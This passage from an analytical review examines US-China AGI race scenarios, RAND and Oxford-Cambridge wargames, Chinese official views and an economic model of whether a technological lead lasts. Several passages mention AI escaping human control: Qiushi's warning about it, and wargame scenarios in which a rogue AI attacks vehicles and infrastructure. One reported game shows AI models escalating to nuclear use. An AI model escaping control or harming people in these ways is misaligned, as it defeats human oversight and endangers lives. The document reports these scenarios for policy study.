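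Anthropic's introduction goes further than the scenario. It describes Chinese firms "even overtaking America", authoritarian governments shaping the rules, and an "authoritarian triumph". In the scenario, American models are still slightly better, and nothing suggests that Beijing writes the rules for countries outside the markets it supplies.

The gap in model quality in scenario two is close to today's. Anthropic puts the current American lead at several months or more, and Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts it at roughly two to three months. The scenario's 2028 differs from the present mainly in how widely people use Chinese AI. If Anthropic is right about the results, a country can gain influence abroad without a clear win or a lasting lead. That weakens the case that reaching AGI first is what matters, at least for the milder forms of influence.

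### How an American and a Chinese lead differ on paper

In these texts, the United States uses a lead to write rules, share benefits and negotiate, while China uses one to spread repression, though the means are much the same. In "The New '90s", Washington decides who may have AGI, and in "Authoritarian Advantage", China offers technology through "strategic partnerships". Anthropic regards foreign reliance on Chinese data centres as a source of power for Beijing, yet recommends "locking in trusted American infrastructure" abroad.

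Some of the difference rests on good evidence. Anthropic cites the Chinese authorities' use of facial recognition, biometric data and communications surveillance in Xinjiang, and says that Chinese exports of such technology have helped autocrats elsewhere stifle dissent. It is reasonable to expect better AI to make that repression cheaper and more thorough. But a government that buys surveillance equipment gains power over its own citizens without necessarily becoming obedient to the seller, particularly if it can find another one.

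The evidence that an American lead would be benign is weaker. Anthropic says that in scenario one, democratic values shape the leading models, which make it harder for authoritarian states to violate civil liberties. It doesn't consider an American government that uses those models for surveillance at home or threatens to cut off an ally during a trade dispute. "The New '90s" doesn't explore either possibility.

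RAND's team wrote for American policymakers, and Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies it wants to restrict, which helps to explain these omissions. The Wire China reports that American AI companies have cited the danger of losing to China when asking for new energy infrastructure, the removal of state regulation and access to copyrighted data. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* compares Anthropic's policy writing to religious dogma, with unquestioned beliefs and disregard for contrary evidence. That is too harsh on the sections about chips, which contain plenty of evidence, but it seems fair about the claim that democratic values would follow from American technical leadership.

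American authors also don't expect the United States to accept a Chinese lead, though many country-first scenarios expect China to accept an American one. CNAS recommends that Washington prepare to reverse-engineer or steal AGI if China gets it first, and run an exercise on when and how to intervene to stop China from developing it. If American strategists would respond to a Chinese lead with theft and possibly sabotage, they have little reason to expect Beijing to accept an American lead.

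### Whether China is trying to get there first

CNAS considered four interpretations of China's intentions and didn't choose among them. It concluded that China's approach to AGI is probably a messy and still-developing mix of all four. AGI is rising on Beijing's list of AI priorities, but it is not the "North Star" for China's AI community that it is in Silicon Valley, and it may never become one.

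Other researchers differ on how central AGI is to China's AI strategy. In the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, Johnson (2025) argues that China is deliberately pursuing AGI. He traces the aim from a 2017 national plan, which included "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory", through local programmes from 2020 to the State Council's AI+ plan of August 2025. In his account, the Party wants both frontier breakthroughs and wide adoption, and expects each to help the other.

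This argument depends heavily on vocabulary, and the Chinese term for AGI can also mean general-purpose AI. Kyle Chan, who writes the newsletter High Capacity, found that officials use it almost interchangeably with plain "AI". For example, a set of measures from Beijing's city government has the term in its title but offers the usual support for computing, data, models and applications, and doesn't mention a radical transformation of society. If Chan is right, counting references to AGI in Chinese plans would greatly overstate the state's interest in it.

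Analysts can misread American policy in the same way. An article in China-US Focus comparing the two countries' paths presents a 2019 American executive order as part of a strategy for leadership in AGI, although the order's title refers only to artificial intelligence. Analysts in each country may be mistaking the other's ordinary industrial policy for a race to AGI.

Chinese experts also disagree about what would count as reaching AGI. According to American Affairs, one school believes that AI will reach general intelligence by learning from the physical world through robots and self-driving cars, rather than through larger language models. The Fifteenth Five-Year Plan (2026 to 2030) mentions this "embodied AI". Perhaps the most influential view is that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, so the country that uses it most widely wins. Brookings' *China is running multiple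 AI races* similarly describes Chinese companies as playing a "different game" from American ones, even as they rush to build world-class models.

The strongest evidence of Chinese interest in AGI comes from the people who run those companies. Chan notes that many of them, including DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, speak openly about pursuing it. By November 2026 some were also talking about self-improving AI. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that the Chinese developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement a very plain idea. It seems to him that Chinese companies have begun to believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. That would matter for the scenarios, because a company that expects AGI to be a very good product has less reason to fear coming second than one that expects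 an intelligence explosion.

China has companies that want AGI, but its government has not clearly made AGI the goal. A Chinese dash for AGI is therefore less certain than the scenarios tend to assume, though the government can change its priorities quickly and would not have to start from nothing.

### Chinese views of AGI and American dominance

The Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, has published a warning that AI may not stay under human control. Qing Yuan (2026), in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance"), writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. The essay adds that AI could develop unexpected goals during an intelligence explosion and might even threaten human survival. The journal's website repeated the warning eleven days later in Qiushi's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026).

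Matt Sheehan, an expert on Chinese AI policy quoted by jacquesthibs, considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. It may still be the journal's own view and not a change of policy. The phrase for "intelligence explosion" is also ambiguous, since some Chinese readers take it to mean a looser "burst" of intelligence. The essay doesn't call for slowing down, but Zeng, in People's Daily, said it would be better to go a little slower and lay solid foundations for safety. He also warned against letting AI development become an arms race. His interviewer complained that some developed countries had the accelerator pressed to the floor.

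The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers have been preparing for some of the dangers that Anthropic's researchers describe. Fear of losing control counts against the idea that China's leaders would simply trust an AI to be loyal. But it doesn't show that China would stay out of a race, as suggested by the fact that Anthropic warns of the dangers of AI while building some of the most advanced models.

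Chinese officials' objections to American power are mostly about what Washington is already doing. Qing Yuan accuses "individual countries" of imposing round after round of export controls, splitting the industry's supply chains and bypassing the United Nations in favour of exclusive clubs. When Anthropic's chief executive called in September 2026 for continued chip restrictions, a foreign ministry spokesman replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the governance of AI, according to The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026). The state-run *Global Times* called his essay a "Cold War playbook". Two months later, Premier Li Qiang warned against a "digital iron curtain" and promised to help developing countries build digital infrastructure, according to The Standard's *Premier Li urges 'people-centric'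 AI at Wuzhen summit amid tech breakthroughs* (2026).

Science and Technology Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, replied directly to Anthropic's two scenarios. *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) called Anthropic's paper "inexplicably ill-timed" and faulted it for proposing tougher measures instead of dialogue. Because China is behind in chips and has an obvious interest in ending the controls, these public statements are good evidence of how Beijing wants others to see American restrictions, but poor evidence of what it would concede under pressure.

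Chinese scholars have questioned the framework behind the scenarios as well. Su and Jia (2025), in *跨越核技术类比陷阱* ("Getting past the trap of the nuclear analogy"), argue that comparing AI with nuclear weapons hides differences in how the two technologies work and affect the world. They also think treating US-China competition as a new Cold War leaves out everyone else. That criticism applies to most of the scenarios here, in which third countries appear mainly as customers.

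Third countries are central to Di's essay, which comes closest to a Chinese strategy for living with an American lead. He believes Americans hope to win by reaching the "singularity" first, after which a superintelligence could crush less advanced rivals. He compares this hope to the Daoist pursuit of immortality and expects the American AI boom to end as the dot-com bubble did. He thinks China should use subsidies, finance and diplomatic pressure to get as many countries as possible to adopt its AI, "even at a loss if necessary". The essay's editors liken the approach to Mao's strategy of encircling the cities from the countryside. The plan Di recommends closely resembles scenario two, which Anthropic wrote as a warning.

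## Exercises played by officials and experts

In a written scenario, the writer decides how every government reacts, whereas in an exercise other people make some of those decisions, and a few of them have held the posts they are playing. Exercises therefore seem a good way to test whether other countries would comply with the leading country's demands, an assumption that written scenarios barely examine. But RAND's best-known exercises put all the players on the American side and script China's moves. In a longer-running game with a Chinese team, the side that falls behind quite often attacks the side that is ahead.

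### How a RAND session works

RAND used its "Day After" method to study nuclear proliferation and later applied it to an imagined information-warfare crisis in *Strategic Information Warfare*. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has since adapted the method for AGI. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) explains how a session works.

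Ten to 16 people meet for two hours, with no preparation. They play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in an emergency, while the facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. Each player represents the interests of an assigned office but doesn't have to imitate whoever holds it. The crisis is set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world that otherwise resembles the present.

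In the first turn, an expert briefs the group on intelligence reports and public news. The players ask questions, discuss what the United States should try to achieve, and recommend a course of action to the president. In the second turn, the players get more news, usually bad. RAND writes both turns beforehand, so the players' recommendation in the first doesn't change what happens in the second. At the end, the facilitator asks the players how their earlier advice looks in hindsight, and some groups also discuss what the government could have done before the crisis.

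The exercise has no score or winner. Notetakers record the discussion, and RAND analysts then look for the judgments the advice depended on and the capabilities and plans that players wished they had. Smith and colleagues expect American policy on AGI to develop mostly through crises, because AGI's effects are too uncertain for the government to deal with them all in advance. A short exercise can't simulate a whole crisis, but it is easy to repeat with different groups.

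By October 2025, according to Rich Girven of RAND, the programme had run 52 sessions using nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 players per session. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number of simulations in the hundreds. The published findings rest on fewer games than their totals suggest, because some of the reports overlap. *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios* and *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (2026) each draw on 26 games, but both include a scenario called Business and Civil Society, which RAND played in overlapping periods.

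The players vary widely too. Smith and colleagues report four runs of Robot Insurgency, in which 17 of the 50 players were current or former government principals or staff. The other 33 were analysts, 15 of them junior. One session consisted of one government staff member, two senior analysts and nine junior ones, while another had three principals and eight staff. The group in the second session is a much better guide to what a real committee might recommend.

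RAND first looked for officials whose agencies dealt with AI or might be affected by it, then added people recommended by earlier invitees and policymakers who had shown an interest in the subject. This is a sensible way to gather ideas. But people who agree to spend two hours on AGI probably take it more seriously than the average cabinet member, so their sense of urgency may not be typical.

### Two Moonshots: how beliefs about a lead shape advice

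*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of the scenario most relevant to a race between countries. In the scenario, American intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company says it has crossed a performance threshold that represents AGI and asks for direct government support.

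Players had to decide whether to believe either claim. A government can announce a deadline without knowing how to meet it, and a company that wants public money has an obvious reason to say it has reached AGI. Together, the claims could mean that America has already won, that China is about to catch up, or that neither country is close.

The players often favoured helping American companies develop AI faster. They suggested capital investment and looser energy regulation, and looked for ways to give AI companies access to proprietary, sensitive or even classified data. They also wanted the government to cooperate more closely with the companies and to become better at understanding frontier AI at home and abroad. Players could support all of this without believing that the first country to reach AGI could dominate the others, since a government might do the same for any important industry.

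Disagreement about the value of being first mattered more when players considered riskier options. Those who thought AGI would bring a first-mover advantage recommended a more aggressive response, so fast that the government would have to bypass its usual procedures. Players' views of that advantage also affected how seriously they considered measures that would help American AI but could destabilise relations with China. Those who worried more about AI's dangers to humanity were willing to give up some of America's advantage in return for an understanding with Beijing.

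The players' advice also depended on how they defined AGI. They disagreed about how much time the government had to respond, which Predd and colleagues attribute partly to their different definitions. Someone who thinks of AGI as a system that will soon improve itself has reason to hurry, while someone who thinks of it as software that can do most office work has time to consult Congress and the allies. Two officials could therefore recommend opposite policies even if they agreed about every fact in the briefing.

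Players wanted the government to be able to work out quickly whether AGI gave its owner a durable first-mover advantage. That would be very useful, but it is hard to do quickly. Analysts could check how close the nearest rival was and how much compute it had, but they would still have to predict how fast the rival would copy the leader and whether progress at the frontier would slow down.

The players brought their beliefs about first-mover advantage with them, and the exercise couldn't test those beliefs because it stops when a company claims to have AGI, before anyone has used it to gain power over another country. It does show how officials might act on the belief that a lead would be decisive. A player who already favours confronting China may also find it easy to believe in a first-mover advantage, because that belief justifies the policy.

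### Cyber Surprise: Americans facing a Chinese lead

In another RAND scenario, China does get ahead, but only in one field. *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, an article in the newsletter Faster, Please!, describes six sessions from 2025. American intelligence discovers that China has built LING MAO, an AI system that can analyse, write and repair code. As the system comes into use, the United States begins to lose its long-standing access to Chinese networks because China is fixing the flaws that allowed it.

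Over the following week, cyberattacks hit American manufacturing, banking and telecommunications. Others cripple networks in Taiwan just before a typhoon that threatens the island's chip production. The evidence points to Beijing but is inconclusive. The attacker could also be an AI that has escaped its operators' control, or a third party exploiting the confusion.

Many players wanted to retaliate aggressively by sabotaging the Chinese system or by using their remaining access before they lost it. Others raised the possibility of stealing the model. Several described the position as "use-it-or-lose-it", fearing that the balance of power was about to shift permanently. They were willing to risk retaliation even though they had no reliable information about what LING MAO could do or how close American models were to matching it.

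This exercise reverses the roles in the country-first scenario, in which China is expected to accept an American lead. The group playing the US government thinks a rival may have gained a lasting advantage, and instead of accepting it, many members look for ways to destroy or copy its source. CNAS gives similar advice on responding to Chinese AGI, which adds to doubts about whether Beijing would accept an American lead.

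The evidence is only suggestive, because the scenario practically invites sabotage. In the scenario, the United States loses more of its access to Chinese networks every day, so players can see what they lose by waiting. They might have been more patient if the Chinese advantage had been a better model for designing drugs. Players can also recommend sabotage without facing the retaliation that a real official would.

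LING MAO's first known effect is defensive, as China makes its own networks harder to break into. The United States still loses access it values, and might reasonably see the repairs as preparation for an attack. "The New '90s", a written scenario also from RAND, assumes the opposite, that AI is much better at finding flaws than at fixing them. Whether a lead in AI makes a country safer or only more dangerous to others depends a good deal on which assumption is right.

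Uncertainty about who was responsible had an even larger effect in Robot Insurgency. The scenario opens with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure that kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Smith and colleagues found that players who blamed China regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, players wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they thought the United States would need China's rapid help to lock down networks. The second turn reveals that it was a rogue AI. A government that had already begun mobilising against China would then have found it very hard to get the cooperation it needed.

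China is again the scripted attacker in RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games*, which covers seven sessions between June 2025 and April 2026. In the scenario, China runs an influence campaign that exploits American anger about AI safety and about jobs lost to AI, then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Players doubted that ordinary diplomatic, economic and cyber responses would be enough. They also thought the campaign would work mainly because its targets already distrusted the government and AI companies.

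This suggests that a country might also resist an American lead by turning the American public against AI, without matching American AI or fighting the American armed forces. That would weaken the assumption that a lead in AI brings power, because the leading government needs its own public to tolerate the technology. But RAND chose China's strategy, and the players included law students and RAND's own researchers, so the games are better evidence of American worries than of Chinese plans.

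### Games with more than one side

RAND has also built games about relations between states. *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes one about national leaders who have to bring AGI into their societies while dealing with economic, military and cultural problems. It defines AGI as AI with capabilities equivalent to those of humans in most, if not all, domains. Tsunami explores what a country does once it has AGI, a stage that Two Moonshots leaves out. RAND says the lessons are partly about how nations might behave and partly about how to design such a game.

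RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) examines preventive action through a game called Breakwater. RAND designed the game to find out when a competitor in the AI race might use cyberattacks or military force against its rival's AI programme, and how beliefs about the timing of AGI affect the risks it will take. Either country might attack, whether to secure its own lead or to end its rival's. RAND appropriately calls its first results, from a few early plays, "initial observations and hypotheses".

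#### Intelligence Rising

The longest published record comes from Intelligence Rising, a game that academics at Oxford and Cambridge have developed since the late 2010s to explore possible futures and make players more aware of catastrophic risks from AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, which together took almost 200 hours.

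Two teams play the American and Chinese governments, and two play technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. Each turn covers two years, and in it every team chooses two policy actions and divides its research capacity among AI projects without knowing what the other teams are doing. Teams can keep their choices secret. Players can propose almost anything, from issuing more visas to blockading Taiwan. The facilitator decides what happens, taking into account each team's budget and its military, cyber and soft power, and sometimes rolling dice.

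In the game, AI research advances through four levels, ending in what Gruetzemacher and colleagues call radically transformative AI, which changes society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. A state can win by building up military, cyber or soft power, but under some conditions everybody loses. Each team that deploys the most advanced AI has to make its own roll for safety, and one unsafe system makes the game end badly.

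These games often end without a single winner in AI because several teams reach the top level in the final turn. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe this as "winners take all rather than winner takes all". This result is evidence against assuming a clear winner, but the rules partly explain it. Each turn covers two years, so teams that finish in the same turn could be many months apart in reality. The game therefore can't represent leads as short as the two months in *AI 2027* or the six months in Bostrom's example. Facilitators also sometimes introduce a public research breakthrough, which helps the teams that are behind.

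Teams in the game could also lose their lead to theft. The facilitators list the theft of models or algorithmic secrets among the most common events in all their games. Late in a game, one side often led in AI research while the other led in cyber power, so a single successful theft could change who was ahead. Cyber power was occasionally strong enough to give a team a decisive strategic advantage and end the game before anyone had built radically transformative AI. The rules therefore allow one side to dominate, but this didn't happen often.

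In quite a few games, the side losing the AI race attacked the winning side by cyber or military means. For example, China and Tencent might discover that Alphabet was close to the top level and launch a joint operation to stop it or steal the technology. In a few games, somebody used nuclear weapons. The games made the facilitators much more worried about war. They think a government with no treaty to protect its independence could see a rival's AI deployment as a threat to its existence and feel justified in attacking.

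The facilitators concluded that a good outcome with one dominant AI depends on a prior agreement that democratic and non-democratic governments will both keep their autonomy. They became more willing to accept a Chinese win if such an agreement were in place, although they describe themselves as strongly committed to Western values. This is nearly the reverse of the scenario in which the leading country dictates foreign policy, because here the leader makes its lead tolerable by promising not to dictate to others. The facilitators admit that this promise would be difficult to trust, since a country that got the most advanced AI first could break it.

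Few of their games included an agreement to slow down or to develop the AI jointly. When one did, the facilitator privately asked each party whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with substantial research capacity chose to cheat. No team delayed deployment because of safety concerns, though facilitators offered the choice in almost every game and many players knew a lot about those concerns. However, a game with a known last turn encourages cheating, because players don't have to deal with each other the following year or live in the world after deployment, as real governments and executives would.

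Players also made very different assumptions about government control in the two countries. The Chinese government and company teams spent most of their turns planning together at the same table, though nobody had told them to. American companies often deceived their government and usually wanted something in return for cooperating. Even when they partnered with it, they often kept the final say over deploying the most advanced AI. The American team very rarely used the Defense Production Act, which the United States uses to rebuild its lead in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*.

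The unity of the Chinese teams may reflect Western expectations more than it reflects China. Of the 43 games, 21 took place in the United Kingdom, seven in the United States and seven in other countries, none of them China, while eight were entirely online. The players came mainly from think tanks, university courses, training programmes and student groups, and four games were for AI companies. At least 39 games included some people who had expertise in AI or its governance, or were training for such work, so the players were well informed about AI, but not necessarily about how Beijing makes decisions.

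Taiwan also often became an issue. In about a third of the most recent games, China's need for compute was the main reason for its actions towards the island, which led to an invasion and the seizure of Taiwan's advanced chip factories. Losing the factories set American companies back and slowed AI development, but didn't stop it. The seizure could also help China if it managed to restart production. An American lead that depended on Taiwanese chips would be vulnerable to an invasion, a risk that the written scenarios mostly ignore.

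#### How much the facilitators shape the result

The record of these games has serious weaknesses. Three facilitators helped design the game, ran it, and then wrote the paper about it. They drew their conclusions from memory and notes, but had filled in the standard record form for only 17 of the 43 games. They had also compared experiences over the years, so their matching accounts of what usually happened are not independent. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge these problems.

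Some of the findings also follow from the game's design. The facilitators report that governments are slow and that companies outpace them, but they built the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. This may well be realistic, but the game can't confirm it. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) overstates the result in reporting that the project "validates growing alarm" about runaway competition. People who were already alarmed built a plausible model of their concerns and found that players behaved accordingly.

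The AI Futures Project ran tabletop exercises while writing *AI 2027*. The exercises helped the team discover how people might react at various points in the story, and may have prevented some mistakes. But where the exercises and the published story agree, they aren't two separate pieces of evidence, because the team used the exercises to write the story.

### Exercises inside governments and outside the two powers

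Governments have also run such exercises. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, has described a classified simulation that the White House held in 2022. It matters mainly as a sign that the subject had reached senior officials several years before RAND began its series. Because the simulation is classified, it is hard to treat as evidence. Outsiders can't examine the briefing materials or compare the players' decisions with those of other groups.

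Canada's exercise in the spring of 2025 lasted a full day, far longer than a RAND session. CIGI, a Canadian think tank, held it with the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet. Participants from government, academia and business worked partly in breakout groups, two of which had facilitators from Policy Horizons Canada, the government's foresight organisation. The longer format gives people time to disagree and revise their views, but makes the exercise harder to repeat with many groups.

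Canada depends heavily on the United States for trade and defence, and would probably have to decide how far to align itself with an American AGI project over which it had little control. Many more governments would face Canada's choices than those of the American or Chinese government, so a Canadian exercise is valuable even if it reveals nothing about who would win the race.

RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the European Games* draws on 17 games played between October 2025 and February 2026, either in Europe or using European scenarios. Players considered what Europe would need to cope with the harmful effects of advanced AI. This is useful preparation for an AI crisis, but deciding whether to obey the country that owns the best AI is a different problem.

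Organisers could test the compliance assumption more directly by telling players acting as an allied cabinet that they would lose access to AGI if they refused an American demand, such as joining a trade embargo against China. The organisers could also vary the quality of the alternative Chinese models. If the players gave in only when there was no alternative, a country's influence would depend more on controlling supply than on reaching AGI first.

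### How far to trust the results

Six runs are too few to establish how often officials would choose a given policy, even if every player had held high office. RAND's runs also differed slightly, because Smith and colleagues adjusted the scenario and its policy options as they went along to sharpen the discussion. This is reasonable for an exploratory exercise, whose aim Girven describes as "not prediction but preparedness". Problems arise only when someone cites the results as experimental findings.

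Small changes in a game's instructions can alter its outcome. War on the Rocks' *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* describes three versions of a game in which AI models played two nuclear-armed states in a border crisis. In the first two versions, the players set their own goals and avoided war, even after one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. In the third, the organisers told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons. The organisers ran each version only a few times, and AI models may respond to instructions differently from people. Even so, the result suggests that players in a game about an AI race may race partly because the organisers told them to win.

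The players' nationality causes another problem. In the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), American players took the part of China in a crisis over Taiwan. They backed down when facing a human-led American National Security Council, but attacked the islands of Kinmen and Matsu when facing one run by AI. The institute thinks the AI's signals that it was trying to minimise confrontation may have encouraged them. But the institute also warns of mirror-imaging, in which people assume that a foreign government thinks as they do.

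Even portraying one's own leaders appears to be difficult. Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed that American players struggled to switch from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other after an election. If Americans find it hard to imagine how the other party would govern, they are unlikely to predict reliably what the Chinese Politburo would do. More Chinese players would help, though an academic in Beijing might also misjudge how China's leaders would act.

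The most important limit of country-first scenarios is that they often assume one country's lead. LING MAO is ahead because RAND wrote the scenario that way, so the players' discussion cannot show that China could build such a system or keep its advantage. In Intelligence Rising, the players have to earn their lead, but its value still depends on the rules and the facilitator's judgment. If a player defeats a rival with superior cyber power, that shows it is possible in the game, but whether a real country could do the same depends on how its rival's networks and weapons work.

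Exercises are better at showing what people do when they believe a lead would be decisive, and researchers could test this more rigorously than they have so far. They could randomly assign similar players to two versions of Two Moonshots that differ only in what intelligence analysts tell them. One group would hear that rivals could probably copy AGI within months, and the other that the first country would probably stay ahead for decades. If the second group recommended sabotage or emergency powers much more often, that would be good evidence that the belief was driving the advice.

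Such an experiment would not show which group of analysts was right, but the belief that the first country to reach AGI will gain permanent dominance can be dangerous even if it is wrong. If AGI spread so quickly that being first brought little lasting power, a government that held this belief might still attack a rival's data centres, and the rival would have to respond to a real attack.

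## Economic models of whether a lead lasts

The first country to reach AGI would begin with a lead of months or perhaps a few years. Rivals might then copy the technology and catch up, or the leader might use its early gains to pull further ahead. Scenario writers and game designers usually choose one of these outcomes in advance. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the RAND economist Sytsma (2026) built a model that can produce either outcome, to find the conditions under which a lead would last.

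### Precedents for catching up and for pulling away

In a newsletter summary also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma points out that rivals eventually wore down Britain's lead in machinery and America's in semiconductors. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who argues that the winners of past technological revolutions were the countries best able to spread a technology through their economies, which were not always its pioneers. The Council on Foreign Relations similarly warns that building the best models may not be enough for the United States and China to gain the most from AI.

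The main precedent for some countries pulling away from others is the Industrial Revolution. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) describes how industrialising countries left the rest behind after centuries of similar growth, and asks whether AI will cause a similar divergence. Britain lost its lead to other industrial countries even as the industrial countries together pulled away from everyone else. If AI followed that pattern, neither the United States nor China could dominate the other, but both might have a great deal of power over third countries.

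People who expect rivals to catch up often cite DeepSeek. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which disputes what it calls the durable lead assumption, says the Chinese company matched an OpenAI model in January 2025 after spending $6 million on training, against roughly $100 million for its American competitors. Sytsma replies in the newsletter that a rival with equally good models could still be far behind in using them and in building the infrastructure to run them, so his economic model tracks the three separately.

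### The gaps between leader and follower

Sytsma distinguishes a first-mover advantage, which is temporary, from a decisive economic advantage, in which economic feedback widens the leader's initial lead until the follower has no realistic way to restore the balance in time to matter. The distinction depends on the direction of change rather than the size of the lead, so a country could be far ahead without having a decisive economic advantage, or have one while only slightly ahead.

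The model has two economies, a leader and a follower, which could be countries or blocs. Each makes a single good using capital, human workers and AI. There are four gaps between them:

- Technology quality (Δx) is how much each unit of labour produces, whether a person or an AI does the work.
- Deployment (Δz) is how much AI adds to each economy's supply of labour. It depends on the number of AI agents per human worker and on how productive an agent is compared with a person.
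- Hardware (Δh) is the capacity to run AI, including chips, data centres and electricity.
- Capital (Δκ) is everything else that workers use, such as buildings and ordinary machines, per person.

Each gap is the natural logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's. A gap of 0 means the two are equal, 0.5 means the leader is about 65% ahead, and 4.6 means it is 100 times ahead. The income gap, Δy, combines three of them:

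Δy = α·Δκ + (1 − α)·(Δx + Δz)

Here α is capital's share of output, which Sytsma sets at 0.3. Hardware isn't in the formula because it affects income only by limiting how much AI a country can run. If investors respond quickly and capital costs the same in both economies, the capital gap adjusts until it equals Δx + Δz, and the formula reduces to Δy = Δx + Δz. If investors respond slowly, the capital gap moves towards the income gap by 7–12% of the difference each year.

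### How the gaps change

Three equations describe how fast the gaps in technology, deployment and hardware change each year:

Change in Δx = φ + λx·Δx + β·min(Δz, Δh)

Change in Δz = ξ + ρ·Δx + λz·Δz − τ·max(Δz − Δh, 0)

Change in Δh = ψ + μ·Δy + λh·Δh

In the first equation, a technology gap can shrink or grow by itself (λx), and the leader also learns from using AI more widely (β). The "min" is there because a country learns only from AI it has the hardware to run. In the second equation, better technology makes AI worth using in more places (ρ), while a shortage of hardware slows its spread (τ). In the third, the richer economy spends part of its extra income on hardware (μ).

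| Symbol | Meaning | Range simulated | Basis for the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ, ξ, ψ | Yearly boost to the leader's technology, deployment and hardware during its head start | 0 to 1 each | None |
| λx | Effect of the technology gap on itself: negative if rivals catch up, positive if better AI speeds up AI research | −0.30 to 0.50 | Research on how fast knowledge goes out of date, and an estimate for automated AI research |
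| λz | Rate at which the deployment gap closes by itself | −0.36 to −0.09 | The spread of smartphones |
| λh | Rate at which the hardware gap closes by itself | −0.37 to −0.10 | Building times for chip factories and data centres |
| β | Learning from deployment | 0 to 1 | None |
| ρ | Effect of better technology on deployment | 0 to 1 | None |
| τ | Strength of the hardware limit | 0.1 to 0.9 | None |
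| μ | Extra hardware investment from higher income | 0.003 to 0.1 | Current cloud spending at the low end, wartime mobilisation at the high end |

The head start is a boost that fades after a set period. The remaining terms then determine whether the gaps close.

### A worked example without the hardware limit

If both economies have all the hardware they want, only the technology and deployment gaps affect each other. Both shrink to nothing if two conditions hold:

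λx + λz < 0 and λx·λz > β·ρ

The second is the determinant condition, which requires the forces closing the gaps (λx and λz) to outweigh the two effects by which each gap widens the other (β and ρ).

The same equations give the growth rates. If both gaps grow at a yearly rate r and stay in proportion, then r·Δx = λx·Δx + β·Δz and r·Δz = ρ·Δx + λz·Δz. Combining these gives (r − λx)(r − λz) = β·ρ. When λx and λz both equal λ, the solutions are r = λ ± √(βρ), and the larger one determines how the gaps change in the long run.

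Sytsma's "scaling wall" values represent a case in which AI progress has slowed and rivals are catching up. Both gaps decay at 0.25 a year, with β = 0.05 and ρ = 0.1. The gaps shrink because the product of the decay rates, 0.0625, is well above βρ, which is 0.005. The growth rates are −0.18 and −0.32, and in the long run the gaps halve about every four years.

In the "development flywheel", wide use improves the technology, which leads to wider use. Both gaps still decay at 0.2 a year, but β and ρ are both 0.9, so βρ is 0.81, which exceeds the product of the decay rates, 0.04. The growth rates are 0.7 and −1.1, so the gaps eventually double about once a year.

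If the leader starts with gaps of 0.1 in technology and deployment in both cases, and capital adjusts quickly, its income is initially about 22% higher than the follower's. After four and a half years, that lead has shrunk to around 9% in the scaling-wall case, while in the flywheel case the leader's income is 100 times the follower's.

This shows how much the outcome depends on feedback, but the flywheel is unrealistically fast because it assumes unlimited hardware. Sytsma's flywheel values also include a hardware gap that decays at 0.2 a year and a reinvestment rate (μ) of 0.1. If hardware limits deployment and the hardware gap also starts at 0.1, the growth rate falls from 0.7 to about 0.15. The leader still pulls away, but takes more than 18 years to become 100 times richer.

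### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran the full model 4,000 times, simulating 20 years in each run and choosing each uncertain value at random from its range. He gave the leader a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and tried both fast and slow capital adjustment. His main measure was how often the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's, which requires the leader's income to grow about 26 percentage points faster every year.

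| Head start | Runs reaching a 100-fold gap, fast capital | Runs reaching a 100-fold gap, slow capital |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 62.0% | 58.4% |

A head start eight times as long raises the share by only 16 to 20 percentage points. The gaps eventually close in 20–24% of runs, whatever the length of the head start. In these equations, the head start determines how far the leader gets in 20 years, but the direction of change depends on feedback. If that is right, how fast rivals catch up matters more than the months of lead that scenario writers usually report.

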